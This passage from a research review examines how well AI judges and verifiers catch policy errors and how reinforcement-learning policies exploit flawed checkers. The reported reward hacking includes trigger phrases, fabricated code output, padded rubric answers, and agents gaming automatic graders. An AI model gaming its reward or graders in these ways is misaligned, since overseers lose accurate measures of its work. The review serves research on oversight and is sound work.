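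A model might fail to correct its own error because it lacks the knowledge to do so, or because it doesn't check its own text for errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these causes by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The blind spot is the proportional drop in accuracy when the error is in the model's reply rather than the user's message. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 28% of the time when it is in the model's reply, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%.

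The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average by 89.3%, and fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced it by 76%. The models could therefore recognise many of the planted errors but rarely checked for them, which Tsui attributes to training data with few examples of people correcting mistakes.

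Models had much more trouble catching real errors. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A fresh conversation or a different label can help a model notice errors it overlooked, but it still misses most of its own errors after either change.

*Verification Mirage* measures how much more readily a model accepts its own errors than other models' errors. The six small vision-language models in the study accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers to questions about medical images, but that figure includes a general leniency toward wrong answers from any model. After adjustment for leniency and for how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of acceptance were still 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the verifier had produced the wrong answer itself. A verifier that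 accepts a comparable error from another model half the time would accept its own about 70% of the time at the lower ratio and 90% at the higher one.

Even when the models answered the question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. A narrower check worked better. The model named a visible feature that would distinguish its answer from a rival one, and a fresh copy of the model looked for that feature without seeing either answer. This check removed 23.9% of the false accepts but also 12.1% of the correct ones, so it raised the odds that an accepted answer was right by only about 16%.

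Without such a check, 67% to 96% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and accepted after five rounds of self-correction. At most 5.9% had become correct. The models were small and worked on images, so the percentages may not apply to larger models or to text.

### When better models make the errors

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but verifiers miss a larger share of them. In *Variation in Verification*, 15 models answered 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and each model checked samples of all 15 models' answers. When the answering model was stronger, verifiers rejected a much smaller share of its wrong answers and accepted a slightly larger share of its correct ones. On harder questions, verifiers rejected a larger share of correct answers, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong ones.

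If a verifier accepts a larger share of a strong policy's wrong answers than of a weak one's, the weak policy can look almost as good after checking. Suppose one policy is right 50% of the time and another 70%, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers from both. If it accepts 30% of the weaker policy's wrong answers and 60% of the stronger one's, then 75% of the weaker policy's accepted answers are correct, compared with 78% of the stronger one's. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 3. In a real case, checking by GPT-4o closed about three quarters of the gap between two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model.

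When a strong model wrote the answers, using GPT-4o as the verifier sometimes improved them no more than using the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Strong models may argue more persuasively for their wrong answers, or their remaining errors may be ones that verifiers also make, which would fit the leaderboard results. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies. Hiding the policy's reasoning from the verifier would keep it from being swayed by a persuasive argument, but the verifier could still make the same mistake.

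### Judges that write no text

A judge of a different design might make different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no reasoning. It compared them with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 rubric judgements that people had also made. The material included essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers.

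The decision models were often about as accurate as the language models and cost far less, but they made many of the same mistakes. The team took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets and compared them with the verdicts of the three language models. In 96.0% of these comparisons, the language model had given the same wrong verdict. If the errors were independent, the expected rate would be 50.3%, after allowing for how strict or lenient each judge is in general. For the Decider, the rate was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of the errors.

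Combining the two kinds of judge therefore helped little. The team simulated a system in which a decision model handled the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to a language model. With the inexpensive language models, the combined system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the team chose the confidence threshold after seeing the results.

Some of the answers counted as shared errors may not be wrong. Several people graded 72 of Jev's 84 confident errors, and they disagreed on 62 of those. The judges may also have lacked conventions that the human raters followed, such as how good an essay must be to earn a top mark. But ambiguity can't easily explain all the overlap, because it also appeared in a small number of cases where the raters all agreed.

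The Decider and the language models may also differ more in design than in what they were built from. The Decider is a fine-tuned Qwen model, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is closely related to one of the language models in the comparison, labeled part of its training data. Neither TypeSafe nor the makers of the language models disclose their training data.

### What could exaggerate the overlap

If a question's answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will appear to make the same mistake. The table shows this effect for two equally accurate models whose real errors are independent, on four-option questions where 5% of the keys are wrong at random. With correct keys, the figures would be 33% and 0 in every row.

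| True accuracy of each model | Apparent share of joint errors with the same answer | Apparent CAPA |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37% | 0.03 |
| 80% | 55% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 78% | 0.28 |

Wrong answer keys distort measured overlap the most for accurate models, because these models make few real joint errors and the false ones make up a larger share of the total. Key errors alone could therefore make overlap appear to rise with accuracy, the trend that both Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues report. The trend may still be real, but measuring it properly requires rechecking the questions that strong models appear to miss together.

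Mistakes in human ratings can also make models' errors look more correlated than they are. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the models' errors, measured against human ratings, correlated at about 0.65. If a person misjudged a résumé, every model that judged it correctly would appear to err in the same direction.

This objection applies less to other evidence. Knight and Leveson found the faulty lines in the programs, and Tsui knew the errors were real because they were planted. Ambiguous labels didn't explain most of the overlap in errors among Kohli's nine judges.

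Another problem is that multiple-choice questions limit the possible wrong answers. The 33% baseline assumes that models are equally likely to choose each wrong option. If one option attracts 70% of all errors and the other two attract 15% each, two models that choose independently will still give the same wrong answer on about 54% of the questions they both miss. A judge that chooses the same wrong option as the policy accepts the mistake, whatever the reason they agree, so the overlap still matters in a multiple-choice test. But it may be much lower for open questions, where wrong answers can vary as widely as they did on the AIME questions.

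Many of the models studied are also old. The leaderboard studies and *Variation in Verification* mostly cover models from 2025 or earlier, and Tsui's main result is for models without extended reasoning. The coding-agent experiment and the comparison of decision models are much closer to current practice, and both found large overlaps. But each covers a narrow kind of task and depends on a reference or human label that may reflect only one of several reasonable interpretations.

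### A measurement on current models

A direct test would measure how often a second checker accepts the wrong answers that the first accepted. The running example has 90 such answers, which would give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish independent errors from even moderately correlated ones. Someone would have to determine whether each of about 720 accepted answers is correct, which is feasible for most developers.

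The test should use current policies and judges on new tasks with open-ended answers whose correctness a program, a proof or several experts can settle. For each policy, it should compare three judges: the same model, a different model from the same developer, and a model from another developer. If the judge from another developer accepted far fewer of the errors that the other two missed, such a model would provide a real second opinion on that kind of task. Repeating the test with policies of different strengths would show whether this advantage disappears as policies improve. People should also recheck every case in which two strong models seem to make the same mistake.

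*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses part of this design. It examines whether programs written by twelve models fail together, across 224 problems, five programming languages and three ways of prompting. Programs are open-ended answers, and running them gives evidence that doesn't depend on a judge. Adding judges' verdicts on the faulty programs would also show how often judges wrongly accept the same ones.

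Showing that very reliable checkers fail independently would take an impractically large experiment. Butler and Finelli made this point about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two checkers each accept one in 10,000 wrong answers and fail independently, both will accept the same wrong answer one time in 100 million, and confirming that rate would take hundreds of millions of wrong answers.

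## Whether training exploits the supervisor's errors

Mistakes that are harmless when a supervisor only grades a policy can become dangerous when its grades are used as rewards. If the supervisor tends to accept wrong answers that share some feature, such as being long, training can teach the policy to produce that feature. The same supervisor then accepts far more wrong answers than before. Most of the evidence that a flawed supervisor is good enough comes from experiments with random errors, which a policy can't learn to exploit.

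### Errors a policy can and cannot trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if it depends only on chance and whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something in the question or the answer. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false accept exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce that trigger.

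Suppose three supervisors each have a false accept rate of 30% before training, meaning that they accept 30% of the policy's wrong answers. The first accepts wrong answers at random. The second accepts every answer to a geometry question, and 30% of the wrong answers are about geometry. The third accepts every answer longer than a page, and 30% of the wrong answers are that long. The policy can't influence chance or choose its questions, so training can't exploit the first two supervisors' errors, although the second supervisor gives the policy nothing to learn from on geometry. But the policy can write longer answers, and if it always writes more than a page, the third supervisor's false accept rate rises to 100%.

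### Overoptimized reward models

This problem predates current training methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models trained to predict people's preferences. Because human grades are expensive, they treated one large reward model's scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then optimized a policy against the smaller models. As optimization continued, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stage at which a higher training reward means a lower true reward.

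Simple formulas fit the rise and fall. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting version. When the policy writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the best,

true score = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

and with reinforcement learning,

true score = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*).

Here *α* reflects how useful the reward model is at first, and *β* how quickly its errors outweigh that usefulness. The first curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The team chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more preference data raised the true score the policy could reach.

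Independent noise can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and that the true score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing an answer that scores two points higher then raises the expected true score by one point, so choosing a higher-scoring answer never lowers the expected true score. Gao and colleagues conclude that their reward models' errors must have had some other structure.

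The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on people's preferences.

### Planting errors in a perfect checker

Egashira and colleagues measured exploitation by training policies to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where the correct answer is always known and a program can check every result. They planted errors in that program. Each policy trained for 500 steps and never saw the same question twice. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on 500 new questions.

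| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer that contains a stock opening | 64.3 | 54.3 |
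| Accepts any answer that contains a word linked to programming | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though they also lowered OLMo's final score. Rejecting a common format did little harm because the policies stopped using that format. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, because Qwen switched to Chinese and OLMo added repetitive text that made the language detector fail.

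False accepts that the policy could exploit did much more harm. When near misses earned the full reward, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so the policy had nothing more to learn from. The stock opening also stopped progress, but the reasoning after it was still mostly correct. With the programming word, the policies learned to write code they couldn't run and make up its output, and accuracy collapsed.

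Youden's J, measured at the start of training, would have ranked these checkers in the wrong order. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random gives a J of 0.5, while the checker that caused the collapse started with a J close to 1 because its false accept rate was very low. Narrowing the tolerance for near misses to only answers above the true value, or only those below it, reduced the initial false accept rate but made the results worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward then pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

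### What separates a plateau from a collapse

Two properties of a rewarded feature largely explained its effect: how often the policy produces it before training, and its conditional advantage. Conditional advantage measures whether answers with the feature tend to be better than the rest. To calculate it, the team gave each answer the weight a perfect checker would have given it, then averaged the weights of the answers containing the feature. For example, if four of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of +1 and each wrong one gets −1, so a feature found in three correct answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of 0.5.

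The team trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. These are four of the runs.

| Conditional advantage | Answers with the phrase before training | Share correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases associated with correct answers became more common, and accuracy levelled off. Phrases associated with wrong answers were harmless if they were rare, because they disappeared as the policy improved, but common ones made the policy collapse. Two phrases associated with wrong answers were almost equally misleading, but only the one that was about twice as common caused a collapse.

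A likely reason is that an answer with the phrase and a correct answer without it both earn a reward of 1, so much depends on which the policy produces more often at the start. This would also explain why learning improved when the checker accepted the programming word only some of the time. At 80%, learning was slow but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, where a correct answer earned twice as much on average as a wrong one with the word, learning was nearly normal.

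The harm a flaw does can depend on the policy being trained. Rewarding the programming word had no effect on a Qwen model already trained to follow instructions, because the model never wrote that word. But accepting near misses, which had only stalled the base models, made this model worse at almost every setting.

The broad pattern held across three repetitions and in a shorter experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model. But all these errors were artificial, and the task was arithmetic. Real checkers can have several flaws at once, and a policy has to find them by chance. Gupta and Joshi report that some language-model judges can be led to accept empty answers, and that policies have discovered this during training.

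### Labels that repeat the policy's own mistakes

If the supervisor already shares a policy's mistakes, training can reward them without the policy first having to discover an error to exploit. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an answer key made from the same model's wrong answers. On each question, one of the model's mistakes earned a reward of 1 and the correct answer earned 0. Majority-vote rewards have the same effect wherever the majority is wrong.

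Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that training on incorrect labels was nearly as good as training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the dataset and found that at least 16% of its supposedly wrong labels were correct. They removed these and trained a policy on the remaining 12,769 problems. On three groups of competition problems, this policy scored 8.5 to 10 percentage points lower than one trained on correct labels. It did no better than a policy rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

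The policy's average training reward, however, was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with correct ones, because the policy already tended to give those wrong answers. A developer watching only the reward would have chosen the wrong labels. The policy also explored less, and given several attempts at each question, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. The damage grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, with no threshold below which they were harmless.

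Confirmation bias doesn't explain all their results. Policies trained with random numbers as labels did worse than the untrained model, even though the policies would rarely have produced those numbers. Still, the main finding shows why experiments with random errors can be too optimistic. The correction by Cai and colleagues that needs only the false reject rate failed here even with the true rates, because the errors also depended on which wrong answer the policy gave.

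### Leaky tests

Unit tests that accept some wrong programs accept the same ones every time, which could make them just as dangerous. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared policies that differed only in the tests used to reward them. One group trained with the original tests for 250 short Python tasks, about three per task, and the other with about 100 extra tests per task. The main experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 400 steps, five times with each set of tests.

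The original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, and about half of the wrongly accepted programs that caused the increase had real bugs. But on tasks kept out of training, the two groups differed by only 0.20 points (90% interval: −0.42 to 0.74).

The policy seems to have been rewarded for mistakes it already made before training, without learning to make more of them. The untrained models produced most of the same wrong outputs. On the task where the most wrong programs kept getting past the supervisor, all 55 faulty programs examined were different, so the policy hadn't settled on one way to exploit the supervisor's errors. When a group contained both a correct program and a wrongly accepted one, both earned the same reward, so training didn't favor the wrong one. All the accepted programs were wrong in only 12% to 14% of the groups with any accepted program.

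The result is narrow because training improved these small models by only about two points on the new tasks, which left little improvement for the leak to reduce. The upper end of the interval would be roughly a third of that improvement. Runs of 800 steps with two other models showed no growth in the share of rewards going to wrong programs, but for one of them the experiment would probably have missed a four-point rise.

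*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports a worse outcome. When its developers added programming problems with weak tests to the training set, accuracy on new problems dropped suddenly partway through training. The experiment changed the problems as well as the tests, so weak tests may not account for the whole drop. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that weak tests are safe in longer or harder training.

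The leaky tests also differ from the planted errors because exploiting them usually takes a different wrong program for each task. A single word fooled the arithmetic checker on every question, so what the policy learned on one question also worked on the next. This difference suggests that a flaw may be most dangerous when the same behaviour triggers it on many questions.

### Weak and strong judges

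Language-model judges probably have similar flaws. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A judge marked each criterion as met or not, and the policy's reward was the weighted share marked as met.

The team compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers, but its grades never affected training. Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

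| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of what the policy had learned to earn credit for was therefore wrong. Medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise to the main 7-billion-parameter policy. The panel members are also language models and may share errors, but results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, were consistent with their judgments. There, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving.

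The strong judge made about one seventh as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. Both judges gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, left a required point unstated, or merely covered the right topic. A policy can produce all three kinds of answer for almost any question.

A stronger judge also can't make up for a poor rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that on 78.4% of questions, judges who graded without the rubric preferred the original model to the one trained with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

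A policy can take hundreds of training steps to start exploiting a supervisor's error. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gupta and Joshi planted eight biases in a judge. They report that policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. A 50-step trial would therefore have shown no exploitation of any of the eight.

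### Why accuracy before training can mislead

Suppose a judge rejects 10% of correct answers, and accepts every wrong answer that has a certain feature and 5% of other wrong answers. If 2% of the policy's wrong answers have the feature, the overall false accept rate is 6.9% and J is 0.83. If training raises that share to 90%, the false accept rate becomes 90.5% and J falls to about zero, even though the judge responds to each kind of answer as before. A test on 200 wrong answers before training would have included only about four with the feature, and these would be easy to overlook.

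Error rates can also change without any exploitation, because verifiers miss more of a stronger model's mistakes. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong answers rejected fell from 68% to 17%. In a similar comparison in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro read programs that had passed the original tests and judged how likely each was to be correct. It rated a correct program above a faulty one 89% of the time when a 1.5-billion-parameter model had written them, but only 62% of the time when DeepSeek had written them itself. Guessing would give 50%. The two sets contained different programs, so authorship may not explain the gap.

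A verifier that is more accurate on a fixed set of answers doesn't guarantee better training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a mathematics verifier that was more accurate than a rule-based program on fixed answers. When they used it as a reward, the policy learned to exploit it, and from about step 450 the training reward no longer followed the true reward.

The relevant error rates are the supervisor's on the policy's current answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting them at the start and end of training. Plesner and colleagues measured them throughout training by running the real tests alongside their language-model verifiers. Where no such tests exist, people can grade a random sample of newly accepted answers at intervals. A sample of 100 would be enough to clearly show a rise from 12.5% to 40% in the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Gupta and Joshi caution that, for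 checkers with an answer key, most of the evidence that error rates drift comes from outside reinforcement learning.

### Remedies tested in training

Egashira and colleagues tried replacing the flawed checker with the perfect one on some training steps. With the perfect checker on one step in ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the rewarded feature and learned to combine it with correct answers. The flawed checker then accepted every answer and provided no training signal, so all further learning came from the steps with the perfect checker. This remedy is practical only if a developer can run a trusted check on many of the training questions.

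Repairing labels helped more than adjusting the training method. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 database-query examples by hand. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate when trained on the corrected examples than when trained on the originals. Zhu and Kang also tried five modified training methods on mathematics with half the labels wrong. None came within three points of ordinary training on correct labels.

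Developers can also find the worst tests before training and repair them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of the false accepts. But someone has to write better tests first, and in this experiment they made the training reward more accurate without making the policy much more capable.

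A second score kept out of training can show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel's score this way, but it required three expensive verdicts on every criterion. They also tested a signal that needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much less probable those answers would be without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, the signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training reward peaked at or near the end.

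Stopping early limits the damage but doesn't teach the policy anything more. The second score can also be wrong in the same way as the first. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained with judges that reason before giving a verdict. The policies' answers also fooled the separate judge meant to expose exploitation. Human grades or real tests are a safer source for the second score than another language model.

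Other remedies have similar limits. Gao and colleagues found that penalising the policy for moving away from its starting version had much the same effect on the true score as stopping early. Another team, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, retrained a judge on known false accepts. Average false accepts per training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses recurred. But a new search found inputs that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

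### Larger models and longer tasks

The experiments cover a narrow range of policies. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and few use any model with more than 32 billion parameters. Only seven of the studies test a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models.

In results so far, larger policies don't always exploit the supervisor's errors more than smaller ones. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters overoptimized by about the same amount. The medical policies also behaved alike at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. But these comparisons leave out the most capable models, which can produce a much wider range of behaviour and may find flaws that smaller models never do.

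The larger gap in the evidence concerns long tasks. An agent that spends hours changing files and running programs has many more ways to satisfy a checker without doing the work, and it may be able to alter the checker itself. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the checkers used for such tasks but no studies of training with them. In one audit, 13 leading models exploited automatic graders at rates from 0% to 22.3%, though they hadn't been trained on those graders. The arithmetic experiments suggest that training could amplify this behaviour, but nobody has tested that on long tasks.

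The comparison of leaky and stronger tests offers a good design for that experiment. Two copies of a large model would train on the same long tasks for thousands of steps instead of hundreds, one with the ordinary checker and one with a much stricter version. Throughout training, people would grade samples of each copy's accepted work, using evidence neither checker had seen. If the false accept rate stayed flat under the ordinary checker and both copies did equally well on new tasks, the reassuring result from small models would extend to the systems developers most need to supervise.

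## How many cases can be checked, and how reliably

A language model can judge every answer a policy produces, but some of its verdicts will be wrong. Formal proofs, good tests and careful experts are more reliable, but they cover only some of the answers. A developer with a limited budget has to check every answer less reliably, check only some answers more reliably, or combine the two approaches.

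Coverage is the share of cases on which a check gives a verdict. A test may cover few cases because nobody has written it for the other questions, and an expert because time runs out. A judge covers less if the developer lets it abstain when it is unsure. (Papers on repeated sampling use "coverage" for something else, the share of questions on which at least one of a policy's attempts is correct.)

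### A wider test or a better one

In the running example, the supervisor accepts 720 answers, and 90 of them are wrong. Suppose a developer adds a test that can check 40% of cases, accepts 10% of the wrong answers it checks, and never rejects a correct one. Suppose also that its errors are independent of the supervisor's and that wrong answers are equally common among the cases it can and can't check. The test then checks 36 of the 90 wrong answers and catches about 32. About 58 remain, including 54 on cases the test can't check.

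If *C* is the test's coverage and *a* its false accept rate, the share of errors that remains is

1 − *C*(1 − *a*).

| Coverage | Wrong answers accepted by the test | Errors left, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 58 |
| 40% | 0% | 54 |
| 60% | 10% | 41 |
| 80% | 30% | 40 |
| 100% | 64% | 58 |

Making the original test perfect removes only four more errors, while extending it to 60% of cases removes about 16 more. A test that covers every case could accept 64% of wrong answers and still remove as many errors as the original.

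This favours wide, weak checks only while their errors stay independent of the supervisor's. The easiest way to cover every case is to add another language model, which may wrongly accept many of the same answers as the supervisor. Wide checks can also reject more correct answers because they check more of them. If each test rejected 5% of the correct answers it checked, the original test would discard about 13 and a test with full coverage about 32.

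The developer could also ask people to check some of the 432 accepted answers that the test can't reach. If they checked 50 of these at random, they would find about six of the 54 errors, even if they made no mistakes.

The balance between extending a test's coverage and improving its accuracy changes if the uncovered cases are harder, which is likely when tests are easiest to write for simple questions. Suppose only 18 of the 90 errors are on cases the test covers. The same test leaves about 74 errors, and making it perfect would remove only two more. On covered cases, 6.25% of the accepted answers are wrong, compared with 16.7% elsewhere, so a developer who extrapolated from the covered cases would expect 45 errors in total instead of 90. Extending the test to the harder cases would catch more errors than before, provided it remained accurate there.

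### Letting a judge abstain

A developer can set a judge's coverage by keeping only its most confident verdicts. The risk–coverage curve shows how the error rate among the kept verdicts changes as coverage grows. The table gives an invented curve for the 720 accepted answers, sorted by the supervisor's confidence.

| Share kept, most confident first | Answers kept | Wrong answers among them | Error rate |
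|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 180 | 4 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 360 | 16 | 4.4% |
| 75% | 540 | 42 | 7.8% |
| 100% | 720 | 90 | 12.5% |

If the judge's confidence were unrelated to correctness, the error rate would be 12.5% in every row, and abstaining would reduce the number of answers without lowering the error rate. The method therefore depends on how well the judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

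*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a way to choose the confidence threshold with a statistical guarantee. Its judges decide which of two texts, such as summaries or chatbot replies, people would prefer. A judge gives a verdict only when its confidence reaches the threshold.

The probability the judge assigned to its own verdict overstated how often people agreed with it. On a set of chatbot comparisons, GPT-4-turbo's confidence differed from its rate of agreement with people by an average of 21.7 percentage points. Jung and colleagues replaced this measure of confidence with "simulated annotators". They show the judge five preferences from one human annotator and ask for its verdict on the new case, then repeat this with examples from four other annotators. They average the five resulting probabilities to get both the verdict and the confidence, so confidence is low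 when the simulated annotators disagree.

This reduced the average gap to 9.5 points, but the judge may not have been simulating different people. With randomly assigned labels in the examples, the gap still fell to 11.3 points, so most of the improvement may come from averaging over several prompts.

To set the threshold, the team uses about 500 cases that people have labelled. It starts with a very high threshold and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases that pass. From that count, it calculates an upper limit that the true disagreement rate has at most a 10% chance of exceeding. It then lowers the threshold step by step, as long as this limit stays within the disagreement rate the developer will accept.

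Suppose the developer wants 90% agreement between the judge and people. If 200 cases pass the threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 12, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 9%, so the threshold can go lower. If 300 cases pass at a lower threshold, with 26 disagreements, the observed rate is only 8.7%, but the upper limit is about 11%, so the procedure stops. In a test with GPT-4, choosing the threshold from the observed rate alone met the 90% target for summaries in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

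The full system tries a cheap model first and passes the case to a stronger one if the first isn't confident enough. It uses Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in that order, and abstains if none reaches its confidence threshold. With a target of 90% agreement with people on summaries, it gave a verdict on 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of the splits. On chatbot replies, it gave a verdict on 63.2% of cases with an 85% target and 79.1% with an 80% target. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of the chatbot cases when it had to judge them all. Abstaining therefore improved agreement moderately but left a fifth to nearly half of the cases without a verdict.

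### The limits of guaranteed agreement

The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 90% over the choice of labelled cases, the judge will agree with people at the target rate on the new cases it decides. This covers the judge's agreement with people, not its accuracy. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, the judge agrees with people on 90% of the cases it decides, and the people are right on 85% of those cases. The judge could be right on as few as 75%, because its disagreements might all be on cases where the people were right.

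The new cases must also come from the same source as the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by setting thresholds on replies from one group of chatbots and applying them to replies from other chatbots. Coverage fell slightly, but the system still met its targets in more than 90% of splits. This is encouraging for a developer evaluating a new model, but much weaker evidence about a policy trained against the judge, because training could teach the policy to write whatever makes the judge confident.

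A judge can also share the policy's errors. If both have learned the same false theorem, the judge may confidently accept a proof that uses it, and the case then never reaches a stronger model or a person. Putting the weakest judge first makes this more likely, since one confident mistake by Mistral-7B is enough to keep the case from reaching GPT-4. People may notice such errors among the 500 labelled cases, and the procedure counts them when it sets the threshold. But raising the threshold won't remove errors that the judge makes with full confidence. These errors can use up the whole 10% allowance, and all of them may be on the same kind of question.

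### Sending cases to people

Cases on which the judge abstains are good candidates for human review. In the invented curve, the least confident quarter of the accepted answers contains 48 of the 90 errors. Checking 50 answers from that quarter would find about 13 errors, twice as many as checking 50 chosen at random from all the accepted answers. The experiment with leaky test suites suggested that targeting also works when better tests are the scarce resource.

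Checking only the cases where the judge has low confidence overstates the overall error rate, unless the developer corrects for how the cases were chosen, and misses the errors the judge makes with high confidence. A developer who can check 50 cases might therefore check 40 low-confidence cases and a random sample of 10 high-confidence ones. Ten checks are too few to measure a low error rate, but combined over many batches they would give a useful estimate and could reveal a common high-confidence error.

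The cases where the system abstains are also harder for people. Jung and colleagues collected several human labels for each chatbot comparison they studied. On average, 90.2% of people chose the majority label on the cases the system decided, compared with 81.5% on the cases where it abstained. One person's verdict is therefore weaker evidence on the cases that reach human reviewers, some of which may have no single right answer.

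Human time also runs out quickly. At 55.7% coverage, 10,000 cases would leave 4,430 for people, or about 740 hours of work at ten minutes each. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the constraint as

number of outputs × review time per output ≤ available review time.

When checking every output in full would take more time than reviewers have, they either skip some outputs or spend less time on each. The better choice depends on how many errors a shorter check misses. If a quick check takes a quarter of the time, it finds more errors per hour as long as it catches more than a quarter of the errors a careful check would. Among the 432 untested answers, 50 careful checks that catch 95% of errors would find about six, while 200 quick checks that catch 60% would find 15. But the quick checks might miss the same subtle errors every time, and repeating them wouldn't help.

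Naito cites evidence that time pressure makes reviewers more lenient. When patent examiners get fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid. Hiring more reviewers may help only temporarily. In Naito's model, if the work grows by 30% a year, doubling review capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much material enters review, using countable features such as length to estimate the work each submission needs. The model's growth rates are assumptions, and nobody has yet tested the proposal in an institution.

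### Trying again until a checker accepts

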